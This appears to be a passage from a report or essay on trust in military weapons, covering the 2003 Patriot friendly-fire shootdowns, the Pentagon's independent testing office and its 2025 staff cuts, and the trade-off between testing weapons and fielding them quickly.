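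A reliable weapon can serve a terrible purpose. If an army sets out to kill civilians, better testing will only help it kill more of them. The evidence that official talk of trust hides questions about purpose is weaker. The study concentrates on documents about robotics and AI that use the language of trust prominently, and governments do not usually use such documents to explain why they are going to war. The absence of these questions from the documents does not show that nobody discusses them elsewhere.

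An infantry unit fighting another army might trust a highly lethal attack drone, Wood writes, while a humanitarian peacekeeping force would find it deeply untrustworthy because it is useless for their mission. He also separates a weapon's reliability from its ethical qualities. A drone that holds its fire when civilians are near will destroy fewer targets, but a soldier may have good reason to trust it more. According to the RUSI paper on command, commanders and operators also have to trust the purpose for which an army uses AI. The officers in Lushenko's study seem to think this way already, since their trust changed with the mission and the number of civilians likely to die.

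This answers the objection only in part. In Wood's example, the soldiers decide what their mission requires, and the people the drone targets have no say in it. Trials can show how often a weapon hits the targets its users choose, and the soldiers beside it need to know this even in a just war. Officials who cite those trials as a reason to use the weapon still have to defend the choice of targets.

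## The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The soldiers who destroyed the aircraft thought they were shooting at missiles because their displays showed missiles. They could not inspect the software behind the displays. Their misplaced confidence in it came largely from instructors and commanders, so it was a form of institutional trust.

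### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track". The software classifies each track by its flight profile and other characteristics, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars), and shows the soldiers a symbol for that class.

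One of the characteristics is whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends the signal, and equipment on friendly aircraft replies automatically. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted form, Mode 4. A friendly aircraft whose IFF has broken down doesn't reply, just like an enemy missile.

What the crew does next depends on the operating mode. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). (He is not the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who wrote about trusting groups.) In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes the system an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Automatic mode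 gives the crew few points at which to influence the engagement.

The engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder. In studies before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley and his colleagues found the automatic logic too "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's guidance at the time was not to use it. In the Gulf War of 1991, however, Patriot crews had to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to direct each step, so they switched to automatic. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode.

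According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, Patriot batteries in 2003 were assigned to target only ballistic missiles, though they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The two crews that shot down aircraft were not looking for aircraft.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

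The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found causes in both British and American forces. According to its published summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types found around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have, but the summary does not state who was responsible for tightening them.

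The crew also had less information about nearby aircraft than they should have had. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into their IFF equipment. Mode 4 was working on their side but apparently not on the Tornado's, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. If the same failure also disabled the Tornado's Mode 1, the missing codes made no difference that night, although the Board concluded that they had made the accident more likely.

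If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to engage early, and taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The planners who set the speeds and heights for returning aircraft did not account for where the Patriot batteries were. The Board named eight contributing factors, and the two soldiers at the screens controlled very few of them.

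### The F-16

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that homed in on the radar and damaged it. Nobody was hurt, according to a military spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

It is less clear what happened at the battery. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the radar had locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), which gives no source, says the crew left the radar and launcher on automatic and took cover from Iraqi mortars. If both are right, the system was preparing to attack a friendly aircraft with nobody at the screens to see the track or make a decision.

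By then, pilots had heard about the Tornado. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who dropped decoys, manoeuvred violently and made frantic radio calls when a Patriot radar locked on to them. Such distrust can be as deadly as too much trust, since the pilot might have killed the crew if they had been standing beside the radar.

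### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a mission near Karbala when two batteries and the battalion headquarters reported an Iraqi ballistic missile. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, gives the fullest description of the displays in *Blue On Blue* (2004). He had lived with the battalion before the invasion but had left by 2 April, and he relies on unnamed army sources. They told him the track looked highly credible and unlike earlier false ones. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at one of the batteries,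 Echo.

The tactical director at headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says he meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. The crew could have pressed a tab to check whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. White saw them coming and had less than ten seconds, his father said in interviews cited in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's reproduction of an NBC report.

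Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. US Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference produced a false track, and that the interceptor then switched on its own seeker, found no missile and locked on to White's aircraft, which happened to be nearby. If so, even the speed check might not have helped, because a false track can have a missile's speed. The physicist Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that two similar radars tracking one aircraft could create a "ghost" missile between them. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so its records cannot show which account is right.

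About a hundred miles to the south, another battery's system first labeled the second F/A-18 in White's flight an unknown track, then a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that the battery's officers had orders to launch. They were further back, so they had time to study the flight data, and they held their fire.

### Faults that people knew about before the war

The Defense Science Board says that Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and is puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Tornado's crew may have known of this general weakness, but they didn't know that their own set had failed.

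The false missile tracks had also appeared before the invasion, first at a Patriot battery in Jordan. According to an internal report that the Army posted online by mistake, and that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and doing so could have minimised the problem. But the crews in the battalion that later shot down White had seen the tracks themselves. Riggs watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre in Kuwait shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. One officer reported the problem to higher command every day. The soldiers knew that some missiles on their screens did not exist, but they had no reliable way to tell which, because Raytheon's trainer couldn't get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

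Pilots heard less about the danger. White's father told Riggs that his son's only warning was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado. According to UPI (2003), White said in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns.

The weakness of automatic mode was the problem the Army had known about longest. In 1992 Hawley warned the people who developed Patriot and its training that they were heading for trouble, and set out the research in a working paper. The warning led to no changes. Incidents like those of 2003 also occurred in later operational tests. After the shootdowns, a senior technician on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his old paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is reporting his own foresight, but the Defense Science Board and the British Board, which had no stake in vindicating his warning, both agree with him about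 the training.

### How an accurate system can be wrong half the time

The crews also faced a statistical problem that, as far as the inquiries show, nobody had explained to them. Suppose, for illustration, that the batteries track 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile missiles. The software recognises every missile and wrongly labels only 0.1 percent of the friendly aircraft as hostile.

| | Labelled hostile | Labelled friendly | Total |
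|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Friendly tracks | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Total | 20 | 9,990 | 10,010 |

The software is right about 10,000 of the 10,010 tracks, or 99.9 percent. Yet half of the tracks it labels hostile are friendly. With H hostile tracks, F friendly ones, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of hostile labels that are correct is

Hd / (Hd + Ff)

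A crew told that the system is 99.9 percent accurate will probably think that a hostile symbol has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. In this example, the chance is one in two, because it depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying as well as on the software's accuracy.

The imbalance was greater in Iraq, where the Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missiles. At the same rate of one false alarm per 1,000 sorties, the software would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82 percent of its warnings would have been wrong. Patriots actually fired on friendly aircraft only twice, or about once in 20,000 sorties, but those mistakes were two of their eleven engagements.

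Test firings at missiles could not have revealed this, because they measure only d, not f. Before the war, the general in charge of the Patriots told Riggs's team that "numerous test shots" had made him comfortable with the new missile. By the earlier formula for clean test records, testers would need 2,995 friendly tracks without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that f is below 0.1 percent.

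A matching label from a second battery is also less reassuring than it seems, because Patriot batteries share the same software and may be picking up the same interference. If two batteries made mistakes independently, both would mislabel the same friendly aircraft only once in a million cases, and two matching labels would almost always be right. If they always make the same mistakes, the second label adds nothing and the chance of error stays at one in two. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that matching reports before White's death made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

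Even so, a crew may be right to fire at a track that is as likely to be friendly as hostile. Riggs heard intelligence officers tell the soldiers who later shot down White to expect chemical warheads near Karbala, and one could have killed far more people than an aircraft carries. But the arithmetic does justify a quick check whenever there is time for one. Somebody has to design that check and teach crews to use it under pressure.

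### Crews who learned to defer

The Army had taught its Patriot crews automation bias, the tendency that the West Point experiment measured. According to the Ministry of Defence, it taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley says the Army's position before the invasion was that crews should trust the system without question.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking, and crews qualified for duty by carrying out procedures correctly. A soldier who stopped to question a symbol may have looked slow. After 1991 the Army had also cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles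 for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

More training would have helped only up to a point. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and that expecting them to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable. The military had long required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining it. In practice, Hawley says, this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automatic.

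### Who took the blame

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline. It said the crew had fired within their rules and had misidentified the aircraft because its IFF failed, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board agreed on both points, but it also criticised the rules themselves and the American software criteria, doctrine and training. Someone who read only the American press release could have concluded that a broken British part was the main cause of the accident.

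In White's case, Central Command said soldiers had violated procedures for putting the launchers on launch status. The public summary gave no further details and no reason why the operators had been fooled. An Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director, reasoning that he could have called off the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the Army had evidently not followed the recommendation by then. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the soldiers punished. Hawley mentions no proposed penalty for the officials who shortened the training or ignored his warnings.

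The evidence took a long time to come out. Central Command published its summary of the F/A-18 case 20 months after White's death. The British Parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes a year's delay in the Tornado inquiry partly to difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read.

The crews have a strong defence. They followed their training, had a minute at most, and often lacked the information that would have shown them their mistake. The battery that held its fire suggests that better judgement was possible, but it had more time and wasn't the apparent target. The tactical director is harder to defend, since he ought to have known which mode his batteries were in. But a system in which the order to get ready also causes a launch is badly suited to people in a hurry. Commanders had introduced that arrangement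 only days before, as a safety measure.

The designers can fairly say that Patriot did the job the Army gave it. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine interceptions in nine engagements with ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counts eight as successes and the ninth as probable. A heavy missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and broad criteria for identifying missiles protect a crew from a type that nobody has catalogued. The original guidance had warned against automatic mode, so much of the blame for its later use belongs to the Army.

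This defence is weakest on the design of automatic mode. Hawley says the developers took it over from Safeguard without thinking hard enough about how Patriot's job differed, and left operators able to do little except stop an engagement. The advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Patriot supports this only in part, because the Army made oversight much worse after 1984 just by changing how it used the system and trained the crews.

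### What the Army and the Air Force changed

The first change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They needed its specific permission for each engagement, and there is often no time to get that before a ballistic missile hits. Hawley says this effectively put Patriot out of action, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas the batteries were protecting. He reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

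The British Board made 12 recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added three more, including an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying them out. But Britain had no authority over Patriot's software, so it could only send the Americans its report and ask its liaison officers to follow up.

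The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving data sharing between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. By Hawley's account, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, accepted that the system can be wrong, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training substantially, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley writes that in operational tests of newer Patriot software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

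## The Pentagon's independent weapons testing office, 1983 to 2026

Researchers, technicians and soldiers had warned about Patriot's weaknesses, but none of them could make the Army act. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983, oversees the services' operational tests and is largely responsible for reporting such findings to people who can act on them. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut its civilian staff by about three quarters because he thought it delayed new weapons. The dispute that followed is also about whether soldiers should wait for independent testers to finish or start using a weapon and report what goes wrong.

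### A rifle and an anti-aircraft gun

The M16 rifle was one of the scandals behind the office's creation. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, troops received the M16 without adequate testing and it failed in combat. The rifle had done well in early trials, but the Army then changed the gunpowder in its cartridges. The new powder left more dirt in the mechanism and made the rifle fire faster. Many soldiers in Vietnam had no cleaning kit and had heard that the M16 hardly needed cleaning. Rifles jammed with a spent case stuck in the chamber, and some soldiers died while trying to clear them. An operational test, with ordinary soldiers firing the new ammunition in heat and mud, would soon have revealed the fault.

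In 1971 Congress began requiring the Pentagon to report the results of operational tests. As the National Academies recount, the deputy secretary of defense also told each service to put its tests under a command independent of the developers and the eventual users. But these commands reported to their own service's chief of staff, who usually wanted the weapon. The 1983 law put a civilian office above the services. The Senate backed the law 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

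The letter also names the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun among the scandals that led to the vote. The program was already in trouble at the time of the vote, but the tests that ended it came two years later. The weapon had two 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. The Army wanted it to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Its computer picked out targets, ranked them and aimed the guns, and the gunner decided whether to fire. According to a much-repeated story from the trials, the radar once locked on to a latrine's ventilation fan.

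In the spring of 1985 the Army tested the gun with ordinary crews in mock battles and live firing. John Krings, the first head of the new office, concluded that it did not adequately protect friendly forces in simulated combat and was out of action too often, although it was better than the gun it would replace. That August Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. He said the improvement was not worth the additional cost.

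Weinberger's decision did not follow from the tests alone. Some officials would have taken a modest improvement as a reason to continue, and the gun also had a problem that no repair could fix, because Soviet helicopters now had missiles that outranged it. But he had an assessment from someone whose career did not depend on the gun, and it compared the gun with what tank crews would need in battle.

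### What the law gives the office

The services still run the operational tests, but tests of a major programme cannot begin until the Director has approved the plan. The law, as published by GovInfo, also stops a service from going beyond low-rate initial production (the small first batches of a weapon) until initial operational testing is complete. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US law in plain language, the Director decides how many units of a major weapon the service must buy for testing, contractor employees who worked on the weapon may not run its operational tests, and computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

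The services must promptly send the Director all their operational test results, and the Director reports on them to the secretary of defense and Congress. The Director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. They can take their views directly to the secretary without anyone else's approval. In 1986, Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it protects its crew. It did so after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

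However, the Director cannot stop a weapon from going to the troops. A service has to complete the tests, but the weapon does not have to pass them. If the Pentagon decides to use a weapon before the Director has reported on it, the Director must send the report as soon as possible. The office's influence therefore depends on whether the secretary, Congress and the public read its reports and care about them.

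The law also bars the office from developmental testing, except to give advice. This keeps it from judging its own work, but operational testers may first see a weapon when its design is already hard to change. Independence also does not guarantee that tests cover the right conditions. The office had existed for almost 20 years when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in crowded airspace, a condition that Patriot tests had barely covered.

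The strictest rules also apply only to major programmes, which the law defines mainly by cost. Autonomy makes this limit more serious, because a cheap drone may fall outside the rules even if its software chooses the targets. However, a separate Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons.

### The cuts of 2025

Hegseth ordered the cuts in a memo dated 27 May 2025. He wrote that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", and he thought it slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight.

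The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published the most detailed account of what happened next, *Weapon Systems Testing*, in June 2026. The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then recovered to 45 by January 2026, though unevenly across teams. The team that assesses cyber defences went from ten posts to five and then to nine, while the team for land warfare went from 19 to four and then to five.

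The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. According to Military Times (2026), some programmes had finished their tests, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the drop of 92 is not a count of weapons that lost an independent tester they still needed. In some cases the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary, but it had just lost most of its staff, which gave it an obvious reason to drop programmes.

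Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the cuts (265 divided by 126) to 3.8 after the partial recovery (173 divided by 45). The real increase was probably larger, because Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The office lost access to the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, for which Tate wrote his paper on assurance, manages that data.

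Some action officers, the staff who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they now had to oversee weapons in fields they did not know well. Military Times mentions gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving radars and radios. An enemy would probably use it against an autonomous weapon's sensors and communications, so a tester who does not understand it may leave out the most important trial.

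The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors used to rank roughly equal to two-star generals, which helped when they had to tell a service that its tests were inadequate. More junior civilians now do the deputies' work alongside their own. Amy Henninger, the current Director, told GAO that she was trying to turn these jobs into senior supervisory posts, but they would still rank below the deputy posts Hegseth abolished.

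The office's oversight is thinnest in the Pentagon's fast-growing programmes for rapid acquisition. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets a service skip many of the usual steps to build a prototype or field a weapon sooner. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The low number partly predates the cuts, because the law does not explicitly give the office authority over these efforts. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to grant that authority.

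GAO concluded that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide, but also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. GAO's summary shows that the action officers made the more alarming statement, that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, though Warren's letter and Military Times attribute it to GAO. The officers had seen colleagues dismissed and may have wanted the posts back, but they also know which test reports they no longer have time to read.

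Military Times notes that this is a finding of risk, not a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. The lack of a confirmed case proves little so soon after the cuts, because a weapon tested less rigorously in late 2025 may not see combat for years, and the auditors' files would not include a fault that nobody documented.

Congress has not restored the posts, but its defence policy law for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Lawmakers also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. By May 2026, the office had missed that deadline.

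### Twenty-five years of reports

On 30 July 2026 Henninger restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports, which describe how well major weapons have performed in tests and what is wrong with them. Readers now need a military identity card, which officials issue only after an FBI background check. The press reported the restriction in August. According to *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, the Pentagon feared that foreign adversaries would use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

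The Pentagon has a point. A very patient reader might notice that three reports, each harmless by itself, together reveal when a radar stops working, and AI makes such comparisons easier. But the measure dealt with the problem poorly. Anyone interested could have copied the old reports at any time in the past 25 years. On 17 August, POGO found that the files were still openly available on the same website and that the office had only removed the links to them. POGO then published its own copies.

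Critics also say the restriction is illegal. Greg Williams of POGO told Bloomberg that the 1983 law requires an unclassified annual report without controls on who may see it, and that a 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Warren accused Henninger of a "dangerous reversal". At Henninger's confirmation hearing in 2025, Warren had asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible, and Henninger had replied, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible."

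The Pentagon has tried to limit the reports before. Officials took them off the website for a time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though anyone could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, who ran the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online to hold programmes to account, and noted that the law already allows a classified version for sensitive details. Under Lloyd Austin, Hegseth's predecessor, the Pentagon kept some details out of the public version. Warren objected then too, as Defense Daily reported in *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*.

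Most soldiers carry the identity card and can in principle still read the reports, but journalists, outside engineers and soldiers' families have lost their access. Those groups were the best placed to compare the office's past judgements with how the weapons later performed. Soldiers who trust the office benefit from that scrutiny even if they never read a report.

### The argument for speed

Hegseth set out the opposing view in a speech at the National War College in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something that disappoints. Operational risk is the chance that soldiers fail or die in combat, including for lack of a weapon they could have had. A long trial can reduce acquisition risk while increasing operational risk. Officials are likely to worry too much about faulty weapons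 and too little about late ones, because nobody holds a hearing about soldiers who died because a drone defence was still being tested.

People other than Hegseth's allies also worry about delay. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology and says the Pentagon is slow to learn from modern battlefields.

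A rough calculation helps to show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a further test would take m months, and the weapon would save L lives in each of them. Let p be the probability that the test finds a serious fault, and K the number of lives the fault would otherwise cost. If only lives matter, the test is worth the delay when

pK > mL

Suppose a gun that shoots down attack drones would save four soldiers a month. Delaying it six months for testing would lead to 24 more deaths. If the test has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would kill 50 people, it would save five lives on average, so the army should field the gun at once. But if the gun might fire on friendly transport helicopters, the test may have a 20 percent chance of preventing 150 deaths. It would then save 30 lives on average, so the army should test the gun first.

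These numbers are invented, and real officials would have to guess them, but the formula shows what the argument for speed depends on. The argument is strong during a war, when L is high, and for weapons whose faults rarely harm anyone. It is weaker in peacetime, when a new weapon saves few lives except by deterring an attack. An army can also often issue a weapon for limited use while tests continue, whereas the argument assumes it must choose between testing and fielding.

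Officials sometimes accept acquisition risk openly and on the basis of evidence. In August 2026, as Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports, the US Navy let the submarine *Massachusetts* skip the maintenance period that normally follows a boat's first trials. The Navy said the trials had shown the submarine to be in superb condition, and the admiral in charge of submarine programmes acknowledged that skipping the maintenance was a calculated risk. He could make that judgement because the trials had taken place, but if an official waives the trials themselves, nobody knows how large a risk the crew is taking.

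### Ukraine's front-line feedback

Ukraine offers the best evidence for fielding first. Its drone makers talk directly with the units that fly their drones, often through messaging apps, and may change a radio or its software within weeks when Russian jamming changes. Brave1, a government organisation founded in 2023, connects manufacturers with the armed forces. Under a related scheme, units earn points by uploading videos of confirmed strikes and can spend them on drones of their choice, so money goes to the products soldiers find useful.

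A two-year trial could not keep up with this, because by the time it ended, the testers would have measured the drone against jamming that the enemy no longer used. A strict reliability requirement might also have kept some of Ukraine's most effective weapons out of use. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets. But each cost only a few hundred dollars, and they also estimated that small drones caused more than half of Russia's equipment losses.

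Most of those failures destroyed only a drone, so the argument for tolerating them does not apply to a weapon that attacks the wrong target. A human pilot also chose the target on a video screen for most of these drones, so their record is weak evidence of how often software would choose badly.

Ukraine's method also requires a war. American forces preparing for a conflict in the Pacific have no front line there to learn from, so they have to use exercises instead. Several Army divisions tried out the Hunter WOLF, an unmanned ground vehicle, in exercises in 2026, according to Defense Daily. Soldiers can learn in an exercise whether a vehicle gets stuck or can carry enough, but they will not face an enemy who has spent months learning to defeat it.

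### The failed trials of 2025

Several uncrewed systems failed in American military tests in 2025. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and another had run into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks before that test, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. He was rescued. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error.

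In November The Wall Street Journal reported problems with systems from Anduril, a defence technology company that favours rapid development. More than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed during another Navy test off California in May, and sailors had warned that such failures could kill people. In August a test of Anvil, the company's drone interceptor, had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that it fails often because it tests constantly, that the purpose of testing is to find failures, and that these problems were normal in weapons development.

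This answer is sound but incomplete. A trial in which nothing breaks is probably too easy, and nobody died in these trials. An engineer who learns in May that the boats stop responding can fix them before a war. If reporters treat every failed trial as a scandal, companies will have reason to run easier trials and keep quiet about the results, which would leave soldiers worse off.

But Anduril's answer is an argument for testing, and it doesn't justify cutting the people who oversee it. The value of testing also depends on someone without a stake in the product recording each failure, checking that the repair works and keeping the weapon out of service until it does. According to Reuters, the maker of the boat that capsized its escort was already building dozens of boats a month for the Navy. When production runs ahead of testing, the faults that testers find may have to be fixed in boats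 that sailors already have.

The Journal also reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that the drones crashed and missed their targets. Feedback from the front worked in this case, but the soldiers had to discover the fault in battle, where a crew may lose the position it is protecting if its drone fails.

### What users can and cannot report

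Users are good at finding common, visible faults. A crew soon notices that a drone loses its link near a certain type of jammer or that the controls are awkward in gloves. Crews may also try things no tester thought of. The expected number of reports of a fault is n × p × d, where n is the number of times people use the weapon, p is the probability that the fault occurs in each use, and d is the probability that users recognise and report it when it does.

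Suppose an army uses the radar-hunting munition 10,000 times. It fails to launch once in every 20 attempts and attacks a civilian radar once in every 1,000. Failed launches happen in front of the crews, who report nine out of ten of them. Wrongful attacks happen far away and destroy the munition, so crews learn about and report only one in 20.

| Fault | Times it happens | Share reported | Expected reports |
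|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to launch | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Attacks a civilian radar | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

The engineers would receive 450 complaints about launching and perhaps none about civilians. If they respond conscientiously, the munition will become much more dependable for its crews but remain just as dangerous to everyone else. Greater use helps reveal rare faults, because an army sees far more firings than any one crew, but it does not help much when d is close to zero.

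Several things keep d low for civilian harm. Survivors usually cannot reach the manufacturer, and the crew may see only a video feed that ends at what the software labelled an enemy radar. The Ukrainian points scheme rewards confirmed strikes, which is sensible for choosing between drones but gives a unit no reason to submit video of a strike that went wrong. Raising d requires an institution to investigate strikes, keep the weapon's data and listen to people outside the military.

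Reports of faults help only if somebody receives them, as soldiers in Kuwait found when they reported Patriot's false tracks. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from 10 Pentagon projects that use AI, for instance to identify targets or process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after it entered service. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The answers still matter because monitoring in service would have to replace long trials if the Pentagon fielded its weapons sooner.

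The House of Representatives' defence policy bill for 2027, passed in July 2026, offers a partial remedy. It would set up a Pentagon programme to collect and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not yet begun to debate its own version at the time. The programme would help with faults that somebody notices, but testers would still have to look for the others, for example by flying the munition past civilian radars in conditions likely to confuse it.

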